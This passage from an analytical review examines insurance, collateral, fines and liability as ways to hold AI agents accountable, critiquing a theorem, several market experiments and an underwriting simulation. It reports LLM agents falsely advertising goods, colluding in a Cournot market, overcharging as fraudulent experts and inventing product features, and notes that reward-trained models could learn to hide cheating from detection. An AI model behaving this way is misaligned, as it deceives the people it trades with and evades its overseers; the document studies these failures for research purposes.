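- Solvency: the insurer's stake is at least L
- Deterrence: the agent's own deductible + the value of its future business > G

The proof works backwards from the last stage. A user with a valid claim will escalate it, because winning pays more than giving up. The insurer expects this, so it pays valid claims straight away. If it refused, it would lose the bond, the fee and some reputation on top of the payout. The agent expects the insurer to pay, so it compares what it would gain by cheating with the deductible and future business it would lose, and stays honest. The verifier rarely has to decide anything, because the threat of a verdict is enough to deter both the agent and the insurer.

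The insurer's stake ensures that the user gets paid but does not deter the agent, which would lose the same deductible whether the insurer had staked $100 or $1 million. The stake therefore appears in the solvency condition but not in the deterrence condition. If misbehaving would gain the agent $40 but lose it future business worth $10, the deductible must exceed $30 to deter it. This is the ordinary deterrence condition when detection is certain, and an agent could meet it by posting a $31 deposit with no insurer involved.

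Hu and Chen argue in prose that the insurer will vet agents, monitor them and charge more for risky ones. This is plausible, but the theorem does not support it, because the game includes neither the premium nor any choice of how hard to audit. In the game, the insurer influences the agent mainly through its ability to refuse cover later, which counts as part of the value of future business. The prospect of refusal does little to deter an agent that can return under a new name, unless insurers also refuse to cover newcomers they cannot identify.

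Audits would matter in a more realistic version, where detection is uncertain. If a good audit raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, the collateral needed in the original example would drop from $70 to about $34. An insurer that did such audits would improve detection, which an ordinary deposit cannot do.

The theorem also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose the loss is $100, the deductible $30, the bond $10, the fee $5 and the reputational cost of wrongly refusing a claim $20. Paying a valid claim costs the insurer $70, after it seizes the deductible. If the insurer refuses, it loses $135 when the verifier rules correctly and gains the user's $10 bond when the verifier is wrong. With a verifier that recognises only half of all valid claims, refusing costs $62.50 on average, so the insurer would do better to refuse. The honest outcome that Hu and Chen describe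 would then fail at the third stage.

The access condition also contains a mistake. The proof gives a user who drops a valid claim a payoff of −L, which includes the original loss, but gives a user who escalates and wins L + B − F, which includes the compensation and leaves out the loss. The comparison therefore counts the loss twice, and the correct condition is L + B > F. The mistake matters most for small claims. Suppose Andy lost $10 and faced a $2 bond and a $15 fee. The published condition, 2L + B > F, holds because $22 is more than $15, but Andy would pay $15 to collect $12 and would sensibly give up.

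The proof also assumes that a winning user pays the fee, although under the rules of the game the loser pays it. If the loser pays, escalating a valid claim to a perfect verifier is always worthwhile, and the condition is unnecessary. Either correction is easy and doesn't affect the rest of the theorem. The omission of the premium and audit effort is more serious, because they are the reason for having an insurer.

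Insuring only promises that software can check is one way to reduce the verifier's mistakes. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a provider might promise that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a given list. The provider deposits collateral to back the promise, and software records what the agent does. If a user challenges the agent's conduct, a verifier checks the record against the promise. This would make verdicts far more reliable than asking a judge whether the agent behaved well, but it leaves out most of what a user cares about, such as whether the emails were any good.

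### How the money could affect an agent

The agent and its operator are separate, although the discussion so far has treated them as one decision-maker. A language model owns nothing and its goals come from outside, and Xu points out that nobody can fine or imprison an agent in any meaningful way. When a contract takes $70 of collateral, the money comes from a person or a firm, so any change in the agent's behaviour has to come from something other than losing its own money.

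Money at stake can influence an agent most directly through the agent's instructions. An operator can tell the model that a failed job will forfeit $70, and the model may then check its work more carefully or turn down a risky job, though only experiments can show whether it does. If the words alone are enough, an operator could write the same sentence without locking up any money. If nobody tells the model about the collateral, a larger deposit cannot influence it this way.

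Deposits could also influence an agent's behavior through training. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward, and a lost deposit could count against that reward. *BE-CTDE* attaches deposits to agents in a system of this kind. As the deterrence condition suggests, a model could increase its reward by hiding its cheating better, because the penalty falls only on cheating that someone detects. Deposits lost in a live market are also slow to affect training, because a deployed model does not usually learn from a single forfeited deposit, and the company that trained it may not be the operator that lost the money.

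The classical theory fits the operator best, because the operator owns the money and chooses the model, the checks and the spending limits. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies one such operator, a provider that secretly chooses between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, and decides how much computing to use. The client sees only the quality of the finished work and pays a share of the value of the result. As the share rises, the provider at first keeps the cheap model and uses more computing. In the paper's main case, it switches to the better model once the share reaches a threshold, provided the quality gain justifies the cost.

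They fitted this theory to six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then had simple learning algorithms play the client and the provider. Both ended up close to the choices the theory predicted. Because the algorithms were built to pursue profit, the result shows that such a contract can work on a profit-seeking provider, but not that a language model would respond to the same terms.

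The stakes needed to justify using a better model depend partly on how much more it costs. On the research questions in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $2.19 more per question than GPT-6 Luna. If Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 30 percentage points more often, an operator would need about $7.30 in fees and collateral at stake on each answer before the switch paid for itself. For purchases worth a few cents, no reasonable deposit would justify it.

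Money at stake makes an agent behave better only if the loss reaches the operator. Polinsky and Shavell likewise argue that if a court fines only an employee who cannot pay the full fine, the employee and the firm together escape part of the penalty. An operator could similarly limit its losses by giving each of its agents a separate, nearly empty wallet.

Exclusion can work without changing anyone's behaviour. Polinsky and Shavell compare it to taking away a driving licence, which prevents harm even if the threat of losing it never made anybody drive better. If users insist on cover, an insurer can keep an unreliable agent's failures out of the market by refusing to cover it. The failures will return if the operator can bring the same agent back under a new name.

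## Do AI agents respond to bonds, fines and liability in experiments?

Several research teams have put language models into simulated markets and penalized cheating. They tested collateral, fines, lost sales and rules that software enforced. Cheating often fell, but it is hard to tell whether the money or the accompanying text caused the drop. None of these experiments gave the agents insurance, in which an agent pays a premium and a third party judges the risk and covers losses.

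Bad trades may become rarer because the market blocks cheating, even if the agents are still willing to cheat. Such agents will probably cheat again in a market that doesn't block it.

### Collateral behind a quality claim

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran the experiment closest to real collateral. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller could make a high-quality item for $4 or a low-quality one for $2, and could advertise either as high quality. The platform charged $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for anything else. A high-quality item was worth $12 to buyers and a low-quality one $4, but they learned the true quality only after paying.

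In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also deposit $8 to back a claim that an item was high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could then pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
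| Sells low quality as high and keeps any collateral | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high and loses its collateral | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a cheating seller that posts collateral earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. When p is above one quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns.

Lei and colleagues worked out what would happen if everyone acted purely in their own interest. Honest sellers would back every high-quality claim with collateral, since this costs them nothing. Buyers would refuse claims without collateral and challenge every false one. Cheats would lose money if they posted collateral and find no customers if they didn't. Buyers could therefore recognise honest sellers by their deposits, which economists call separation.

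The table shows what the agents did, averaged over five runs of each version.

| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low quality sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False claims fell from 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers also listed fewer falsely advertised items in the first place, so their behaviour changed.

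The buyers did not behave as predicted. They bought every item on offer in both versions, including all the falsely advertised ones. Lei and colleagues do not report how many sellers posted collateral or how many buyers challenged a claim, but the profits strongly suggest that no seller ever lost a deposit, unless the published totals leave out forfeits. In the market with collateral, cheating earned sellers $84 per run, which is exactly 14 sales at the full $6 each. Even one lost deposit would have lowered that figure. The buyers' total is also what it would be with no challenge fees or payouts. If so, either the cheating sellers posted no collateral and buyers bought anyway, or buyers never challenged a claim.

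This result is compatible with deterrence, because a threat can deter without anyone carrying it out. But the sellers were responding to a description of the penalty in their prompts, which included a worked example of the loss, and not to any loss they had suffered. Buyers bought everything, so a seller maximizing profit would have offered no collateral and cheated, making $54 a round instead of the $17 from honest trade. Even with ratings alone, the GPT-4o sellers did not come close to following this strategy. All ten together made $1,234 per run, when constant cheating would have made them $5,400.

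Other text had effects just as large. In a further test, Lei and colleagues opened a message channel for sellers and posted bad news in it about rising platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within a week. Actual costs and prices stayed the same. With ratings alone, false sales averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, fewer than the 14.0 that remained with collateral and no messages. Adding collateral cut them to zero after the news about fees and to 1.0 after the news about the loan. After the price-war message, they only fell from 9.8 to 8.0 with collateral, a difference well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues attribute this weak effect to squeezed profit margins, but the platform set the prices, so a message could not have changed anyone's margins.

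The baseline was also unstable. In another set of runs with ratings alone, sellers listed 131.6 falsely advertised items per run, almost three times as many as in the main comparison. It is believable that collateral reduces cheating, particularly since Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it did so among AI sellers facing human buyers, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

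Lei and colleagues also analysed the reasoning that sellers wrote down before acting. Sellers wrote mostly about repairing their reputations when there were only ratings, but wrote about quality and truthful advertising when there was collateral. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that enforcement changes how agents think. However, the sellers may have been repeating their prompts, which had just explained collateral and honest advertising.

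### Did the fine matter, or the notice?

A fine works only if the authority can collect it, because nobody locks up the money in advance. Collecting is easy in a simulation, where software keeps every firm's accounts.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) fined AI-run firms for colluding in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms each made two products. Such firms can collude without communicating if each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival, so that both face less competition. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

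One group of firms faced no rule. A second group had a notice in the prompt that prohibited collusion and dividing up the market. For a third group, a program monitored the market data for signs of collusion. When it found them, it first warned the firm, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round (and at least $200), and as a last resort suspended the firm from trading. Each arrangement had 90 runs.

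| | No rule | Written rule | Warnings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written rule made little difference on average, but it lowered the score of the Grok-4 Fast pair from 3.20 to 2.40 and raised that of the GPT-5 Mini pair from 2.93 to 3.60. Warnings and fines lowered the score in all six pairings.

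Most of this was a change in the firms' behaviour. The program left firms free to choose their output unless it suspended them, and it imposed only 12 suspensions in 90 runs. Firms still broke the rule, and the program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines, faced a fine rate of 100% of its profits and had not completed a single round without a violation.

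The effect is hard to attribute to the fines alone, because the fined firms also received a new notice every round. The notice listed the firm's current status, its rival's status and the penalties so far, and it advised the firm to "diversify across commodities". The collusion score measures how far firms fail to diversify. The written rule also prohibited specialising, but its text was the same every round and contained no information about how the firm was doing. Separating the effects of the fines and the notices would have required a group that received the notices without paying any fines.

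*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of money from the effect of words. Its agents were merchants running on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote product listings and often invented features to win customers. A merchant that attracted complaints lost reputation and, as a result, sales. In terms of the deterrence condition, it risked losing future business but had no collateral at stake.

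The platform could not check the listings and had only customer complaints to go on, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues therefore designed this penalty:

reputation lost = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, τ the rate that the platform ignores, r the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, and c the overall severity of the penalty. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise them less and catch fewer of their lies. They set λ at about 3.6 and τ at about 7.5%. If 20% of customers complain, a merchant with a reputation of 0 loses 0.125c and one with a reputation of 1 loses 0.575c.

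Honest merchants kept all their sales when a low rate of complaints was ignored, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no such allowance. A similar allowance could protect an honest provider's collateral against mistaken claims. The allowance also lets a merchant tell a few lies without penalty, but the models were bad at exploiting this. When Yang and colleagues told the models to stay just under the limit, they overshot it, and 47% to 77% of the features they added were false.

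To find out what changed the merchants' behaviour, the researchers compared four groups:

- no penalty and no extra text
- no penalty, plus a general note asking the merchant to reflect
- the penalty, plus the same general note
- the penalty, plus a note that drew attention to the merchant's own falling reputation and sales and asked it to reconsider what might have caused them

The general note had almost no effect on what merchants wrote, even with the penalty added. The penalty still helped buyers by moving sales away from merchants with bad ratings, but those merchants kept lying. Only the specific note changed what they wrote. When a merchant kept that note in memory for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by 57 to 62 percentage points with the two open-weight models and by 17 to 34 points with the other two. Without that memory, merchants went back to inventing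 features as soon as their reputations recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since merchants lied when there was no penalty and held back when lying lost them sales. But merchants also became honest without any penalty if the note appeared every round or spelled out the honesty rule. The penalty may therefore have worked mainly by triggering the note at a useful moment.

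The wording mattered a great deal, though. Explaining in every round how lying leads to lost sales still left about half of the added features false. Simply telling merchants to be honest left between 63% and 80% false when they were under pressure to compete.

### Punishing cheats or preventing the cheating

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares seven safeguards with a market in which agents could only talk. The 18 agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, and each made one of three goods but wanted the other two. They bartered, and an agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. After round 50, Ng and Shen started adding scripted agents that never delivered, and by round 151 there were 16. The table gives the cumulative utility of the honest agents, in points.

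| Safeguard | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no scripted cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree to use it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents cut ties with cheats and seek new partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines (2, 4 or 6 points) and then suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | No safeguard | 318 | 1,209 |
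| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 points | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Filing costs 1 point, a guilty agent pays 5 and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Governance, contracts, the court and private punishment all penalize cheating. None requires a deposit, but the contracts come closest to a bond because the two sides agree on the penalty in advance and the victim receives it.

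Three of these four did worse than talk alone. The agents scripted to cheat regardless of penalties can't explain the poor results, because the gap had already appeared in the first 50 rounds.

Contracts mainly reduced trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with talk alone. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire unanswered, and they broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due. Ng and Shen point out that an agent that intends to deliver anyway gains little from a penalty clause and takes on risk by signing one. It also has to propose, review and sign the contract before it can trade.

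The researchers attribute the failure of the court and of private punishment to agents seldom using them. This cannot fully explain it, because a market in which nobody punishes anybody should do about as well as one with no punishment. Agents may have punished each other more than this account implies, losing a combined 4 points each time. Chance may also have affected the results, as each market ran only once. When the researchers later reran the mediation market with language models given a crude sabotage prompt in place of the scripted cheats, the honest agents' total rose by 14%. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

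Governance, which Ng and Shen adapted from the fines in the Cournot experiment, performed as well as talk alone in the first 50 rounds and did better only after the scripted cheats arrived. Fines could not deter those cheats, but a suspension could keep them out for three rounds at a time. The advantage of governance, if real, probably came from blocking bad trades.

Mediation also stops agents from taking the goods without completing their side of the trade. When both sides hand a trade to the mediating program, it either completes the exchange or cancels it. This is more like escrow than a fine. The program was free to use, and 58% of trades went through it.

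Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, similarly tested liability as a rule that agents could not break. Four experts and four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded in a market resembling car repair. Each consumer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the experts could tell which. Experts could provide a full treatment, which cost them $6 and solved either problem, or a cheap one, which cost them $2 and solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth $10 to the consumer, who could also stay out of the market and keep $1.60.

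In single encounters without any rule, experts always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the full one, whether the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff or gave them no objective. Consumers stayed away, and the market collapsed. Under liability, the software forced experts to solve the problem, and every consumer hired one. But the experts still overcharged whenever they could, and they set a price of $8 for either treatment, although competition should have pushed it down to $5.

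No expert in this experiment paid damages. In real life, liability usually means paying afterwards, so an expert could weigh the expected payment against the $4 it saves by providing the cheap treatment. Erlei and Meub did not test whether GPT-5.1 would make that comparison.

They did test what happens when consumers can see which treatment they received, which stops an expert from billing for a different one. This addresses one form of the hidden effort behind moral hazard. Letting consumers see the treatment reduced fraud in laboratory markets with people, as the table shows. The markets with GPT-5.1 ran for 16 rounds. The experts had no set objective, and consumers could not recognise them from one round to the next.

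| | People | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big problems given the cheap treatment, treatment hidden | 73% | 99.8% |
| Same, treatment visible | 53% | 100% |
| Share of possible gains achieved, treatment hidden | 13% | 47% |
| Same, treatment visible | 34% | 9% |

Even when consumers could see the treatment, they chose experts mostly on price and did not work out from those prices which treatment the expert had an incentive to give. An expert could therefore keep giving the cheap treatment at a low price without losing customers.

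### Why the results differ

Penalties worked better when a program imposed them than when agents had to. The program in the Cournot market fined firms automatically. In Ng and Shen's experiment, the court and private punishment both depended on agents to act, and both worked poorly. The buyers studied by Lei and colleagues apparently never won a challenge, though a successful one would have gained them $7 after the fee. In one set of markets, Erlei and Meub let GPT-5.1 consumers recognise experts that had cheated them before, but the consumers kept hiring self-interested experts. The four consumers in each market earned $55 between them over 16 rounds, when they could have made $102 by staying out of the market. The Agentic Risk Standard may have the same weakness, because it requires users to file a claim after a loss, and an agent acting as the user may not file one.

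Agents also seem to respond more to reading about a penalty than to paying it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers a possible reason. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gains from a contribution while the contributor loses. People typically start by giving about half and then give less as they see others holding back. In Teo's human comparison data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

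The models did react to information in the prompt. When Teo told the largest one what the others were contributing on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each one-token rise in that average, much as many people do. But it did not change its play from round to round, and it usually kept contributing even when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a standard way of playing a familiar type of game and keep using it.

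This fits the merchants that ignored their falling sales until a note pointed out the decline. It would also explain why a punishment option did not make Teo's agents more cooperative, as it does with people. In that version, players could pay to penalise each other after seeing the contributions. Teo describes the option as "inert" and found that agents penalised players who had contributed, and losing tokens for contributing gives a player no reason to contribute more next time.

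Responses also depend on the type of model. In one test, Yang and colleagues warned merchants in the prompt that lying would damage their reputations. Under strong pressure to win, 48% of the features GPT-4.1-mini added were still false, compared with 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma. Size also has an effect. Teo's model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly adjusted to what others gave. More reasoning does not necessarily bring more cooperation. Ng and Shen cite an experiment with costly punishment in which ordinary language models contributed 69% to 94% of the maximum, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27% to 63%.

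A more calculating model might respond better to a well-designed bond, because it would work out that cheating would lose it money. It would also be more likely to find a loophole in a badly designed one. In the market with optional collateral, for example, such a model would have cheated without posting any.

The six experiments tested how already trained models react to text about money. None trained a model on the penalties it received, though such training could change how it responds. Earlier training already affects how models play. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than versions without that training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using fines as a training signal but have not yet tried it.

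The objective in the prompt could matter more than any penalty. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, the share of big problems that got the cheap treatment fell from nearly 100% to about 2%, without any penalty. Honesty instructions failed in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, probably because merchants were also told to beat their rivals, whereas fairness was the experts' only goal.

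The operator writes that objective, but none of these experiments included an operator with money to lose. They therefore did not test whether penalties deter operators, the case that the classical theory fits best.

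## What did the simulation of underwritten agent deals find?

Hua and colleagues tested the Agentic Risk Standard on 5,000 simulated jobs in which a provider agent had to hold the user's money before anyone could check the result. Users' losses fell by 61% when the underwriter charged only the fair premium, and by 24% when it charged twice that. Fewer jobs failed, too. But part of the improvement came from jobs that never took place, and the simulation did not count what users lost when a good job did not go ahead.

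The simulation uses no language models. It represents each provider mainly by its chance of losing the money, and everyone else follows a short formula or a random draw. The results follow directly from the formulas, so a reader can check most of them by hand. Hua and colleagues call the simulation "intentionally minimal" and did not try to match real failure rates. Chandler Fang, the founder of t54 Labs, told Lichtenberg that the paper was a "first step" and that detailed models of risk should follow.

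### The rules of the simulated market

Each job gets a random size and a random chance of failure. The sizes follow a log-normal distribution, which produces many small jobs and a few very large ones. The median job is about $55, the mean is about $112, and the largest of 5,000 jobs would typically be around $4,000. By comparison, the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted averaged 32 cents.

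The average chance of failure is 15%. About six providers in ten fail less often than that, and one in ten fails more than 30% of the time. Every failure costs the whole principal. For comparison, the best models in the purchasing benchmark by Chen and colleagues failed one payment task in 80.

The underwriter starts by estimating the risk:

estimated risk = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp

Here p is the true chance of failure, fn is the share of real problems the underwriter misses (false negatives), and fp is the share of sound jobs it flags (false positives). If both error rates are 10%, a provider with a true risk of 15% appears to have a risk of 22%.

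The estimate determines how much collateral the provider must post:

collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s × (estimated risk − m)))

Under the formula, the required collateral rises along an S-shaped curve from almost nothing for safe providers to almost the whole principal, M, for risky ones. A provider whose risk equals the midpoint m must post half the principal, and the steepness s controls how abruptly the requirement rises around that point.

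The premium then covers the part of the loss that the collateral would not:

premium = estimated risk × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)

Here λ is the loading, so at λ = 1.0 the user pays twice the fair premium.

The user separately estimates the provider's failure rate from 100 of its past outcomes, with random error added to represent imperfect memory. The user wants cover if the expected loss, weighted for risk aversion, is greater than the premium. A hundred outcomes is a lot of information, so if a provider fails 15% of the time, about two-thirds of users would see between 12 and 18 failures. In a real market, this record could be less informative because the provider may have changed its name or model.

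Hua and colleagues set the provider's chance of posting collateral by hand, rather than having the provider calculate whether to post it. The chance is 90% when the deposit is a small part of the principal and falls to 10% when the deposit approaches the whole principal. If the provider refuses, the user cancels half the time and otherwise goes ahead without cover, paying no premium.

### One job, and two others

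In a hypothetical $100 job, the chance of failure is 15%, the midpoint is 0.20 and the steepness is 10. The underwriter estimates the risk correctly and adds no loading.

The exponent is −10 × (0.15 − 0.20), or 0.5, so the collateral is $100 / (1 + e^0.5), or about $38. That leaves the underwriter with about $62 at risk, and the fair premium is 15% of that, or about $9.30. A user who wants cover gets it about 60% of the time. About 20% of jobs go ahead uncovered after the provider refuses to post collateral, and about 20% are cancelled.

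The table compares this job with a safer one and a riskier one.

| Chance of failure | User's expected loss without cover | Collateral | Fair premium | Premium at a loading of 1.0 | Jobs cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $18 | $4.10 | $8.20 | Roughly one in ten |
| 15% | $15 | $38 | $9.30 | $18.70 | Roughly one in five |
| 40% | $40 | $88 | $4.80 | $9.50 | Roughly two in five |

The riskiest job has almost the same premium as the safest one, because the provider's collateral would pay for most of the loss. A user would therefore learn very little about a provider's risk from the premium alone. In this design, the amount of collateral distinguishes good providers from bad ones.

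The fair premium also costs the user less than the cover is worth. On the 15% job, the user pays $9.30 for cover worth $15. The provider pays the difference, because it forfeits $38 on 15% of jobs, or about $5.70 per job on average. On the 40% job, the user pays $4.80 for cover worth $40, if the user can find a provider to post the $88.

This explains who stops buying cover as the loading rises. A user with an accurate estimate and no aversion to risk would stop buying it for the 5% job once the loading passed 22%, for the 15% job once it passed 61%, and for the 40% job only once it passed 700%.

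### The reported results

Hua and colleagues first varied the loading, with an underwriter that made no errors. Take-up, the share of jobs with cover, fell from 0.446 with no loading to 0.126 at a loading of 1.0. Compared with a market without underwriting, users' losses were 61% lower with no loading and 24% lower at a loading of 1.0. Failures fell by 12% to 23%, with no clear trend, which Hua and colleagues summarise as roughly 15 to 20%. The underwriter ended with −$1,412 when it charged no loading, $3,419 at a loading of 0.1 and a peak of $9,431 at 0.6.

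The next runs varied the underwriter's error rates, with no loading. An underwriter that missed every risk and raised no false alarms ended at −$67,483, but its customers benefited. Take-up rose to 0.820, and users' losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the range.

This last result follows from arithmetic. An underwriter that misses every risk estimates the risk as zero, so it charges no premium. In the simulation, it covered about 4,100 jobs for free and lost about $16 on each. An average $112 job with a 15% chance of failure has an expected loss of about $17, and the provider's small deposit covers some of that. Hua and colleagues rightly conclude that high take-up does not show that a market is healthy.

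### Where the savings came from

Users' losses fell partly because some jobs had cover and partly because cancellations prevented some failures. With no loading, 44.6% of jobs had cover and cancellations removed another 15 to 20% of failures. These add up to about 60 to 65%, close to the reported 61% fall. At a loading of 1.0, only 12.6% of jobs had cover, so cancellations probably account for much of the 24% fall.

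The loss figures also leave out premiums. A user who pays a $9.30 premium counts as having lost nothing if the job succeeds, or if it fails and the user gets $100 back. At the collateral settings of the worked example, users would pay about $17,000 in premiums for the covered jobs. Without underwriting, users' expected losses would total about $84,000. Counting premiums as a cost would therefore reduce the saving from 61% to about 40%.

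When the premium is fair, users as a group get back from the underwriter only what they paid in. Insurance still helps them, because it replaces an occasional loss of $100 with a regular cost of $9.30. But their total costs fall because of the providers' forfeited collateral and the cancelled jobs.

Failures fall in the simulation only because some jobs do not happen. Each provider's chance of failure stays the same whatever it has at stake, and forfeiting a deposit has no effect on its later jobs. Hua and colleagues describe the fall in failures as a benefit to the whole system, in which collateral deters risky transactions.

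Most of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded. For every failure that cancellation prevents, the market loses between five and six successful exchanges among jobs with a 15% chance of failure, and 19 among jobs with a 5% chance. Since no provider posts collateral more than 90% of the time, even a perfectly reliable one would have at least 5% of its jobs cancelled when the underwriter required a deposit. The simulation assigns no cost to these cancellations.

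The formulas give a rough estimate of how well the collateral rule picks out bad jobs. If every job in the simulated market had to pass the collateral step at the example's settings, about a fifth would be cancelled and failures would fall by about 27%, compared with 20% if the same share of jobs were cancelled at random. The failure rate among the remaining jobs would drop only from 15% to about 14%.

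This weak screening results from the hand-set posting chances, and providers that cared about profit would behave differently. Suppose each charges a $2 fee, payable on success, for a $100 exchange. The 5% provider expects to earn $1.90 in fees and forfeit $0.91 in collateral, so it would post every time. The 15% provider expects to earn $1.70 and forfeit $5.70, so it would always refuse unless it could raise its fee. The 40% provider would also refuse. Collateral would then screen much better than it does in the simulation, but it would also exclude the average provider. A thief, however, would post $38 to get $100. The simulation treats thieves and careless providers alike, so it cannot show which effect would matter more.

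### Did the underwriter really go broke?

An underwriter that estimates every risk correctly and charges the fair premium has an expected profit of zero, whatever the sizes of the jobs, but a single run can end above or below zero by chance. Hua and colleagues instead call the underwriter with no loading insolvent and take its result of −$1,412 as evidence that a fair premium cannot cover unusually large losses and that an underwriter needs a positive loading.

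If R is the part of the principal that the collateral does not cover, the underwriter earns p × R on a covered job and pays out R with probability p, so its result on that job has a variance of p × (1 − p) × R². Take-up of 0.446 means about 2,230 covered jobs. At the settings of the worked example, adding up their variances gives the final balance a standard deviation of about $2,000 from chance alone. At the other collateral settings that Hua and colleagues tried, the standard deviation would be between about $1,300 and $3,400.

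A loss of $1,412 is therefore ordinary bad luck. At the example's settings, roughly one run in four would lose at least that much, and about half of all runs would make a profit. A single failure on a job worth a few thousand dollars could account for the entire loss.

The same applies to the jump to $3,419 when the loading rose to 0.1. At the example's settings, a 10% loading would bring in less than $2,000, so chance probably accounts for most of the $4,831 swing. Hua and colleagues attribute the fluctuations in the failure figures to simulation noise, but they don't consider noise as an explanation for the underwriter's balance. They used a fixed random seed, which lets others reproduce the run but doesn't show how much another seed would change the outcome.

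The practical conclusion is still correct. A real underwriter has running costs, and one with limited reserves and no expected profit will eventually have a run of losses that exhausts those reserves. The simulation doesn't include running costs or a point at which the underwriter has to stop trading.

Repeating the runs would have easily settled the matter. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents under a shared limit on irrecoverable losses and ran each setting with 300 different seeds. The agents stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, which puts the chance of a breach below 1.3% with 95% confidence. Mohammadi also measured how much useful work the limit blocked. All routine purchases went through, but only 14% of purchases during a sudden rush to buy did. Comparable figures for the Agentic Risk Standard would show how many good jobs its users give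 up for each loss avoided.

A flat percentage loading is also a crude way to charge for the risk of large losses. Leaving collateral aside, a $10,000 job that fails once in 1,000 times and a $100 job that fails once in ten times both have a fair premium of $10. They therefore carry the same loading, although the first could cost the underwriter a hundred times as much. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium with an extra charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. That average is $200 for the large job and $100 for the small one, so the large job would cost more to insure.

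### What the underwriter's errors do

The underwriter's errors are less random than the word "noise" suggests, because two providers with the same true risk always get the same estimate. When both error rates are 10%, every provider with a true risk of 5% is estimated at 14%, and every provider with a true risk of 40% is estimated at 42%. The underwriter can therefore misjudge whole classes of provider, but it never makes the individual mistakes that a real underwriter would make, such as trusting a bad agent because of its good record.

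Hua and colleagues varied each of the underwriter's two error rates from 0 to 1, so the rates add up to more than one in half of the combinations. In those cases, the underwriter rates the safest providers as the most dangerous. When the rates add up to exactly one, it gives every provider the same estimate.

The paper's account of how errors affect failures contradicts itself. It reports that failures fall most, by about 19%, when the underwriter makes few errors of either kind, but then reports that they fall by about 40% to 42% as false alarms increase.

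The formulas support the second figure. An underwriter that flags every sound job estimates every risk as 100% and demands nearly the full principal as collateral. Providers post that much only 10% of the time, and users cancel half of the remaining jobs. So 45% of jobs end in cancellation, and failures fall by about the same share. The underwriter that knows nothing about its providers therefore scores better than the one that judges each of them perfectly, because users cancel almost half of its jobs.

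This case also explains why users' losses fall by about 53% when false alarms are common. Providers' refusal to post collateral limits cover to about 10% of jobs, and another 45% never happen. Together these make 55%, close to the reported figure. Hua and colleagues suggest instead that high prices leave only high-risk users, who still benefit from cover. But with full collateral the underwriter has almost nothing at risk, and the premium on a $100 job is only about three cents.

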